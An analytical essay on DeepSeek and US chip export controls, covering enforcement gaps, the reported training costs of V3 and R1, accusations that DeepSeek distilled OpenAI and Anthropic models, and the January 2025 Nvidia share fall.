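On 5 February 2025, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argued in a RAND commentary that DeepSeek had exploited gaps in how the US government wrote and enforced its export controls, and that Washington should close those gaps rather than lift the controls. Heim had defended the controls days earlier, so the people who hold this view overlap with those who say the controls work slowly.

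Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official who directs the AI centre at CSIS, made the case at greater length in a March report for CSIS, attributing much of DeepSeek's success to "the lagging impact of the flawed first package" of chip controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the October 2022 rule had let through, so if Allen is right, the model was a test of that rule only and is little evidence of what a better one could do.

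### How the first rule went wrong

Allen's account relies on unnamed government sources, who told him that officials knew the 2022 rule would block the A100 and H100, and expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017. The officials also assumed that Nvidia would need several years to develop a chip that stayed under one of the rule's two limits. They didn't realise that Nvidia could slow the links on finished A100s by blowing tiny electrical fuses, which it normally uses to switch off defective parts. The H800 needed some redesign, but this didn't take years.

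Lin and Heim say the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month, while former officials told Allen that it was clear inside the government by December 2022. The department did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. In roughly the year before the ban, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although some of those chips were not for AI. Allen told The Wire China that Tencent said it had enough A800s and H800s to last several years. Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle the banned originals, because these two chips were so close to them.

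Allen also points out that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each chip it sold to China was one that another customer, usually an American one, could not buy. By this reasoning, the gap in the rule gave Chinese companies more computing power and left their American rivals with less.

### Other failures and the proposed remedies

Lin, Heim and Allen list several other failures, some of which have more to do with China's ability to make its own chips than with V3.

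| Failure | What it allowed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 rule exempted fast chips with slow links | Legal sales of the A800 and H800 | The October 2023 rule; faster updates in future (RAND) |
| The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed | Legal sales of the H20, which is good at running models | Restrict the H20 (RAND) |
| News of the ban on high-bandwidth memory leaked months early | Huawei stockpiled at least a year's supply | Act sooner, without warning (RAND, CSIS) |
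| Officials did not watch chip manufacturers closely enough | TSMC made more than two million dies for Huawei's shell companies | A January 2025 rule that limits production to approved designers; severe penalties (CSIS) |
| The US banned some chipmaking tools only for certain Chinese buyers | Other buyers sold their tools on to SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips | CSIS proposes no specific change |
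| The Bureau of Industry and Security lacked money and staff | Smuggling | More money, agents, technical staff and data tools (RAND, CSIS) |
| Chinese companies could use data centres abroad | Access to chips they could not import | The AI Diffusion rule (RAND) |

Allen thinks officials compromised on the memory ban and got the worst of both options. At a House hearing in April 2025, he said they had debated whether to mount a surprise attack or no attack, then settled on "attack without the surprise" (Hendrix and Lennett's *Transcript*, 2025). He also said the government had the legal authority it needed but lacked the capacity and the will to use it well.

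The bureau lacked capacity, with fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all kinds of sensitive American exports worldwide. *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo compared that sum to the price of "a few fighter jets" when she asked Congress for more. Allen testified that the budget had since fallen, adjusted for inflation. He also wants the intelligence agencies to help find smugglers, as they did during the Cold War.

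Smugglers often route goods through third countries. Singapore was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but the shipping address for only 2%. Companies can lawfully pay from one country and take delivery in another, so the difference does not measure smuggling. The leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, still cited Singapore when they asked for stricter controls on shipments through third countries.

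Helen Toner told Congress that chipmaking equipment is a "huge piece that often gets neglected", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). The sales to SMIC illustrate her point. Allen's sources say SiEn and Pensun, two Chinese companies, told American suppliers they would make only older kinds of chips. The two Chinese companies bought more tools than they needed, and SMIC acquired the surplus in late 2024 and early 2025.

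The proposals are weakest on remote access. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that the Financial Times found two Chinese companies under US sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, had used A100s through a cloud provider. Lin and Heim counted on the Diffusion rule to deal with Chinese data centres abroad, but the government abandoned it before companies had to comply. Neither they nor Allen proposed a separate rule against renting chips.

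### How this view differs from the other two

People who think the controls are futile doubt that better rules would help. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told the news agency AFP that the controls were "ineffective at preventing other countries from developing frontier models", and that nobody can contain a general-purpose technology. But Mark Kennedy, a former member of Congress, told AFP that DeepSeek's success did not undermine the controls' future effectiveness (Prothom Alo's *DeepSeek’s ‘Sputnik moment’ exposes holes in US chip curbs*).

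Allen sides with Kennedy, but he sets a demanding condition. He told The Wire China in 2023 that the United States could sensibly sell China almost everything and use the profits to stay ahead, or sell it almost nothing. He thinks it makes no sense to threaten to cut China off while still supplying it, because that gives China both a reason to replace American suppliers and the goods it needs to do so. In his 2025 report, he calls aggressive rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement the worst option. If Washington can't close the loopholes, this reasoning gives some support to Jensen Huang's case for selling, although Allen does not draw that conclusion.

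Allen and Amodei disagree about why the controls had done so little by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei treated DeepSeek's mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working. Allen thinks the first rule had barely hindered Chinese developers. Some delay was unavoidable, but Allen says the government added a year that it could have prevented.

Lin and Heim argue that if the government had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which compute 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 54 days. If computing speed alone determined the time, the same number of H20s would have needed about a year, and DeepSeek would have needed nearly 14,000 of them to finish in 54 days. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s by early 2025. A better rule would therefore have made V3 slower or more expensive to train and left fewer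 chips for experiments, but it probably would not have stopped DeepSeek from building the model.

### Whether the flaw was obvious only in hindsight

Allen himself did not warn of the problem when the rule came out. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, his long analysis published by CSIS in October 2022, described both limits, called the rule a ban in practice and said the United States was "done with half measures". It explained that the limit on link speed would catch chips built for data centres and spare those in video game consoles, but it did not mention that Nvidia could get around the rule by slowing the links.

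The limit on link speed also had a sensible purpose. Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS said that a test of computing power alone would be simpler but could also cover graphics chips for video games, a market worth $40 billion a year (CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*). Officials may also have thought they had more time. Allen suggested to The Wire China that ChatGPT, released after the rule, may have persuaded them that the decisive period for AI was much closer.

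It is fair to say that the original rule's flaw is easier to see in hindsight, but that does not excuse taking a year to fix it. By 9 November 2022 the technology site Hackaday had reported the workaround in *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed to Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022). The H800 became known only in March 2023, about three months after officials understood the problem, even by the latest date Allen's sources give. A correction in January 2023 could have stopped the H800 before it reached DeepSeek. So the delay probably did more than the original mistake to give DeepSeek the chips for V3.

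### Whether companies can always design around a rule

On 2 December 2023, Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit and the new chip let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". The Economist's *Why America's controls on sales of AI tech to China* called her threat "bombastic". Nvidia had already responded to the October rule with three new chips for China. Just over a week after her warning, Raimondo said that her department was working with Nvidia to define the limits better, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt softens stance on Nvidia selling AI GPUs to China*. One of the three chips, the H20, remained legal for another 16 months.

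The Wire China asked Allen whether this was becoming a game of whack-a-mole. He replied that the new rule had a "gray zone", in which the Commerce Department could review chips below the main limits and block their sale. That safeguard did not stop the H20, and Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20 chips to China in 2024.

Allen's other answer was that the H20 was worse than the H800, so the new rule had imposed a cost even though Nvidia kept selling. This is more convincing. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia had only to slow the links. The 2023 rule uses a score for total computing performance: trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip processes. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) gives the thresholds. A chip falls under the ban in either of these cases:

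- its score is at least 4,800
- its score is at least 1,600, and the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres is at least 5.92

The second test stops companies from combining many small chips to replace a large one. The H100 and H800 score about 15,800 for computing speed, and the H20 scores about 2,400. To keep selling, Nvidia had to cut computing speed by roughly 85%, a much larger sacrifice than slowing the links.

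Companies could still train good models on the chips that the 2023 rule allowed. In November 2024, before V3 came out, Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model trained on H20s. It outscored other open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests. Gupta and colleagues treat this as proof that better software will overcome any limit on hardware. But they put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, far above the figure Lin and Heim give for computing speed, which makes the handicap look small. They also do not compare Hunyuan-Large with the best closed American models. Their example shows that the 2023 rule did not stop Tencent from training a good model, but it does not show how much the training cost.

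The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the usual 80 on an H100. The 2023 rule did not restrict memory, so Nvidia could offer more of it while cutting computing speed. Memory matters most when a model is answering users, which is why Lin and Heim wanted the government to restrict the H20 next.

None of these authors proposes a rule that companies could never design around. They rely on the government to respond faster. Lin and Heim want the bureau to hire chip engineers. At the April 2025 hearing, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress proposed a federal technical team to assess Chinese models and chips before their release. Raimondo had suggested telling companies what a rule was meant to prevent and having government engineers work with theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*. That might help with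 a cooperative company, but Nvidia would still have a strong financial reason to sell the best chip the law allowed.

The government has found it easier to tighten the limits than to enforce them. In November 2025, witnesses were still telling Congress about weak enforcement and staff shortages at the bureau, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). In April 2026, after a classified briefing, two Republican committee chairmen said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage in AI (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). They also accused China of using smuggling and remote access to get American technology, and called for the loopholes to be closed.

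## What the reported training cost of 5.6 million dollars counted

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the company's cost figures in a small table, calculated by assuming that chip time costs $2 an hour. Brookings relied on these figures to argue that scarcity had made DeepSeek efficient, while Amodei used them to argue that nothing unusual had happened.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
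|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts (up to 128,000 tokens) | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (turning the base model into an assistant) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the 5.6 million dollars covers only the model's official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, developers remove or change one part of a design and train the model again to see how much that part mattered. DeepSeek did not present the figure as the cost of developing V3, but much of the public discussion left out this qualification.

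### Whether the figure is plausible

Some arithmetic shows whether V3's training could have fitted into the reported hours. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token allows two for making the prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameters. For V3's pretraining, that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining are about 9.6 billion seconds, so each H800 must have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is roughly a third of the chip's peak with 16-bit numbers, which is about 990 trillion. The peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, which V3 used for much of its arithmetic, so the required rate was well below what the chips could do. Divided among 2,048 chips, the pretraining hours come to about 54 days, which is consistent with the "less than two months" DeepSeek reported.

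Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best open American model before V3, took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, nearly 12 times as many as V3's pretraining. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, made the comparison in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text, but Llama is not a mixture of experts, so it uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. That difference explains almost the whole gap in GPU-hours, which means that V3 was cheap mainly because of its design and that DeepSeek got about as much computation out of each GPU-hour as Meta did.

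These checks show only that the figure is possible. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens and hours it used. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, quotes internal Nvidia records that give the same 2.788 million hours. But the quoted words also appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's own report, so Nvidia's staff probably copied them, which would make the letter weak evidence for the figure. Moolenaar also says that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. If so, the $5.6 million also leaves out their help.

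The total would be $8.4 million at $3 per chip-hour instead of $2. DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own, so it may not have paid rent. At Lambert's market price of $30,000 for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. Over four years of constant use, that is less than $1 an hour per chip, and the rest of the $2 could cover servers, electricity and buildings. The $2 rate is reasonable, but a company that had to buy the chips first would need more than ten times the reported $5.6 million.

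### What the figure left out

The largest omitted cost directly tied to V3 is probably experiments. Lambert estimates that DeepSeek's pretraining experiments used two to four times the computing power it reported for V3. At $2 an hour, that adds $11 million to $22 million, bringing the total to $17 million to $28 million. He bases the estimate on other laboratories' practice of testing ideas on many small models, not on information about DeepSeek. His own team trained about 1,000 versions of a model called Tülu 3 before settling on a method, and a table like DeepSeek's would include only the last version.

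V3 also benefited from earlier models. DeepSeek had already tested its compressed attention cache and its version of mixture of experts in V2, released in May 2024. SemiAnalysis says the cache alone took a team several months to develop. In post-training, DeepSeek used the outputs of an earlier model in the R1 series to teach V3 to reason. The $10,000 for post-training does not include the cost of building that model.

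The $5.6 million probably includes little wasted computing, since DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model during the final run. Any earlier failed runs would be extra, as would salaries. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the report and thought they could easily cost more than $10 million a year. Salary costs may be much higher, because SemiAnalysis mentions alleged offers of over $1.3 million to promising candidates.

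Lambert estimates that running DeepSeek costs close to $500 million a year, including at least several hundred million for computing. He admits that he knows little about business costs in China.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is larger still, at about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them. The firm starts from its count of about 50,000 Hopper chips, which puts the server cost at $32,000 a chip. It doesn't publish its evidence for that count or the prices it used, and refers readers to a paid model for the details. It also doesn't say how many years the $944 million covers. The firm is more confident that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

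SemiAnalysis calls the $6 million headline figure wrong, but the $1.6 billion, even if accurate, is not the cost of V3 either. DeepSeek also uses the chips in that figure to serve customers and develop other models, and it shares them with its parent hedge fund, which uses them for trading. Each figure should be compared with an American figure that counts the same things.

| DeepSeek figure | What it counts | Nearest American figure |
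|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Chip time for V3's official training | "A few $10M's" to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Amodei |
| $17 million to $28 million | The same, plus pretraining experiments, using the multiple from Interconnects | None published |
| About $500 million a year | The whole company, according to Interconnects | Close to or above $10 billion a year on AI at large technology companies, from the same article |
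| About $1.6 billion | All servers, according to SemiAnalysis | No estimate made in the same way |

DeepSeek still has a cost advantage when the omitted costs are included, because American companies also pay for experiments, staff and failed runs. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek spent about a twentieth as much a year as the largest American AI companies, though those companies have far more products and users. The $5.6 million covers only one training run, so it isn't comparable to an American company's annual budget, which covers the whole business.

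The larger figures matter more for the export controls. A company that could build V3 from nothing for $5.6 million would need about 2,000 chips for two months, and no export rule could reliably stop it from getting them. The controls are more likely to slow a company that also needs years of experiments on a much larger stock of chips.

### R1's 294,000 dollars

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no training cost. SemiAnalysis thought this was deliberate, because the true figure would reveal that DeepSeek had more chips than it let on. DeepSeek published the figure that September, when the journal Nature printed a peer-reviewed version. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* breaks it down, again at $2 an hour:

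| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, which matches the table. If these numbers are right, SemiAnalysis was wrong on this point, because 147,000 GPU-hours would not require a large secret stock of chips.

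The $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3-Base. Adding V3's $5.6 million brings the total to about $5.9 million. That total excludes the cost of DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model with A100 chips and of the people who checked the training examples. CTV News reported the $294,000 alongside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The two figures are not comparable, because Altman was talking about building models and the $294,000 covers a late stage of improving one.

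### Whether DeepSeek trained on American models' answers

DeepSeek may also have saved money through distillation, which here means training its models on the outputs of competitors' models. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models.

OpenAI's suspicions became public in January 2025. Microsoft's security team had noticed in autumn 2024 that accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software use its models. The two companies blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then said that Chinese companies were constantly trying to distil American models, without directly addressing DeepSeek. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek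 had distilled OpenAI's models (Taipei Times, 2026).

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer during Nature's review. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the revised paper, they say they pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned indirectly from those models.

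One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that its method worked well enough without them. This is good evidence about R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to imitate, but weaker evidence about the other models. DeepSeek's two statements cover V3-Base's pretraining and R1's reasoning examples, but not every example used to turn V3-Base into a chat model. Lambert also points out that copying is now hard to prove because so much ChatGPT text is on the web.

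### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had accessed the models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed just over 150,000 of these, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.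 Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek and five other companies in a joint advisory. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

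China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times).

Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). That is about 80 times the total in its February report. Most of the detailed evidence concerns later models. For V3 and R1, the public record contains the blocked accounts of autumn 2024 and the agencies' reference to "late 2024", when DeepSeek was finishing V3, but neither shows what DeepSeek did with the data.

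### What distillation would mean for the cost and the controls

Distillation would hardly change the $5.6 million, because pretraining accounts for more than 95% of it and DeepSeek would have had to do that computation anyway. It would instead reduce costs that the table leaves out, such as paying people to write examples and finding out which examples work. Distillation could also improve the model. The GPU-hours would then still be accurate, but V3's quality would partly reflect money that OpenAI had spent, and the comparison with American models would make DeepSeek look more efficient than it was.

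A small amount of text from one model can have a large effect on another. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by a version of R1 still in training, to turn small models from Alibaba and Meta into capable reasoners. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% as many as V3's pretraining data. Anthropic's first report counted 150,000 exchanges, about a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used, so those exchanges could have been useful despite their small share of the total.

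But developers can use distillation only to speed up or skip some stages of training, not to steal a whole model, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, saw strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. The agencies' phrase "critical core" implies a larger role, but EconoTimes notes that neither their advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes.

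Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says observers have mistaken copied abilities for proof that Chinese engineers can get around the rules through innovation, and that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips. The first point has some merit, because if DeepSeek's models depend on American ones, their quality is weaker evidence of what China could build alone.

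The second point holds only for some kinds of distillation. When DeepSeek collects Claude's answers, the chips that generate them belong to Anthropic or its suppliers, so no export rule on hardware applies. Training on the collected answers can take little compute, since all of V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, less than three hours on its cluster. Reinforcement learning needs far more, because DeepSeek's own model has to generate huge numbers of answers for Claude to grade. Chip controls would therefore limit the use of Claude as a grader but do little to prevent training on its answers. To stop that kind of copying, American companies have to control who uses their models.

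Kratsios doubted that distilled models would keep their abilities as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation. Anthropic said in October 2026 that early results showed its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data. If DeepSeek depended heavily on Claude, its next models should perform worse. But their performance may not reveal that dependence, because DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, 2026).

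## Whether cheaper training makes chips matter less, and what the stock market thought

Nvidia's shares fell from $142.62 to $118.51 on Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release (Athrappully, 2025, *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*). The fall of nearly 17% cut the company's value by $589 billion, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a loss of about $279 billion in September 2024, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*).

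Investors were mainly betting on how many chips the world would buy, but many people took the market's fall as a judgement on the export controls. Brookings, for example, mentioned the Nasdaq's drop in its case against the controls.

### What investors were betting on

Nvidia's share price depends on the profits investors expect it to earn in future years, and in January 2025 they expected technology companies to keep buying more AI chips every year. If DeepSeek could train a good model on about 2,000 weakened chips, those companies might need fewer. Athrappully attributes the fall to this fear of weaker chip sales, and Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) likewise describes doubts about heavy spending on AI infrastructure. The other losses fit this explanation, since Broadcom sells AI chips and Oracle rents out computing power.

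The same fear would have made sense if an American company had published V3's methods and cost, which would have had nothing to do with export controls. It is also unclear whether a failure of the controls should have raised or lowered Nvidia's share price. The shares should have risen if investors expected Washington to lift the controls, since Nvidia would regain Chinese customers, and fallen if they expected Washington to tighten them.

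Some investors may still have been thinking about the rivalry with China. Fortune (2025) attributed the fall in technology shares partly to fear that America was losing its grip on AI. But DeepSeek had published V3 and its $5.6 million figure a month earlier without causing a panic. By 27 January its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, so shares probably fell when they did because that was when investors noticed DeepSeek.

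### The argument that efficiency raises demand

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded the same day with a post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again!" In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power would lead factories to install many more engines, as Northeastern University explains. Nadella expected the same of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that three Bank of America analysts also invoked Jevons in a note the next day, predicting that businesses would adopt AI faster as it became smarter and cheaper.

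The paradox does not always hold. If chip time per AI task falls to a tenth, total demand for chips rises only if people want more than ten times as much work done. In January 2025 nobody could tell whether they would. Nadella also had a reason to be optimistic, because Microsoft was due to report its results two days later and analysts expected questions about its AI spending.

Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He expects developers to spend the savings from cheaper training on better models, which can raise demand for chips even if the number of users stays the same.

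### What happened to Nvidia afterwards

Nvidia's revenue has since nearly tripled, from about $39 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, the month of the fall, to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the later figure. The company forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The controls did not stop Nvidia from growing, though it might have sold more with access to China.

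Over the same period, AI became much cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. Yet Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, an AI research group. This is strong evidence against the fear that efficiency would shrink the market for chips. It doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since companies might have bought as many chips to build better models even without the efficiency gains.

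Nvidia's share price is a less reliable guide. It reached a record close of $239.24 on 6 October 2026, twice its level after the DeepSeek fall (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*). By 20 November it had dropped to $125.53, only 6% above that level. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and on the 20th Reuters reported that the US financial regulator, the SEC, was examining Nvidia's accounting. More than half of the slide came before the resignation, judging by the prices in *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (Mawson, 2026), so these events don't explain all of it.

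Nvidia published record revenue on 17 November, and its shares lost 23% that week. They rose 31% on 23 November, when the board reinstated Huang (Hong, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, 2026), and were down about 8% the next day (Deccan Chronicle, *Huang’s Return Fails to Ease Doubts as Nvidia Shares Slide*, 2026). The shares moved this much while chip sales were at a record, which is a reason not to infer much about chips or export controls from one day's trading in January 2025.

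### Whether V3's cost was on trend

Investors were also reacting to the belief that DeepSeek had suddenly made training much cheaper. Amodei's reply, that a cost about eight times lower was on trend, depends on three inputs:

expected saving = (yearly fall in cost)^(years between the models) × (quality gap)

If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold each year, matching an American model one year later should cost a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than the American model it is compared with, and the American company could have matched it with half the compute it used for its own model. That halves the expected cost again, to an eighth of the American model's.

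These inputs are all rough estimates. Amodei introduces the fourfold fall with "I'd guess" and the quality gap with "let's say". The one-year interval is too long by his own account, because he says Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven to ten months before DeepSeek trained V3. With that shorter interval, V3 should have been 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper to train than Sonnet. The actual saving is also uncertain, because he gives only a rough cost for Sonnet. V3's official training was 3.6 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $20 million and nine times cheaper if it cost $50 million.

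Better hardware accounts for part of Amodei's fourfold fall, but it can't explain much of DeepSeek's saving, because the H800 was no better than the H100s American companies could buy. Estimates of algorithmic progress are therefore a fairer test, because they leave out hardware and measure how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold improvement each year. *The Price of Progress* also estimates about threefold a year, but from the cost of running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and gives a main estimate of sixfold. In February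 2026, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was tenfold.

Two other estimates are further apart. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements in small training experiments, and its results imply algorithmic progress of about 2.2-fold a year for large models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. That measure suits a follower like DeepSeek, but the 60× figure depends on weights that the author chose subjectively.

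The table applies each estimate to V3, keeping Amodei's factor of two for quality.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly factor | Expected saving after 8.5 months | Expected saving after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team, 2020 | 1.68 | 2.9 times | 3.4 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 3.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 4.4 times | 6 times |
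| Amodei, 2025 | 4 | 5.3 times | 8 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 7.1 times | 12 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10 times | 20 times |
| MIRI | 60 | 36 times | 120 times |

V3 cut training costs by a factor of 3.6 to nine, which is consistent with most of the middle rows. If the fastest estimates are right, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted. It looks clearly cheaper than the trend only under the 2020 estimate, and Amodei thinks progress has sped up since then.

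This supports Amodei's conclusion, but so would a wide range of other savings. Ho's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so any saving between about three and 32 times over 8.5 months would look normal. The newer estimates are also slightly circular as a check on V3, because their data probably include DeepSeek's own models. The 2024 estimate avoids this problem because its data end in 2023, and it predicts a saving of 4.4 to six times.

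Ho also doubts that better algorithms explain such rapid progress. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before V3, so a tenfold yearly gain would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs aren't different enough to explain a gain that large. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models. Distillation may therefore account for part of V3's saving.

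### Reaching an ability and staying ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) answered one argument against chip controls before DeepSeek released V3. The argument is that rapidly falling training costs make the controls pointless, because any level of performance soon becomes cheap. It can be made even if V3 was an ordinary step in that fall. The paper separates two effects of any efficiency gain. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money.

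Suppose a Chinese company has 1,000 chips, an American company has 10,000, and some useful ability takes 4,000 chips to train. Then someone publishes a method that makes every chip four times as productive. The Chinese company can now train a model with that ability. But the American company can now train a model that would previously have taken 40,000 chips, and it still has ten times its rival's effective compute. Heim and Huang applied this reasoning to V3 and wrote that Americans should be glad DeepSeek had trained it on 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

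The faster efficiency improves, the shorter the American company's lead in time, even if its lead in compute stays the same. If both companies keep the chips they have and share every improvement, the smaller one matches the larger one's current model once efficiency has risen tenfold. That takes about two years if efficiency triples each year, 20 months if it quadruples, and one year if it grows tenfold. To keep the same lead in time as progress speeds up, the American company would have to widen its advantage in chips, which Pilz and colleagues say the biggest spenders have historically done.

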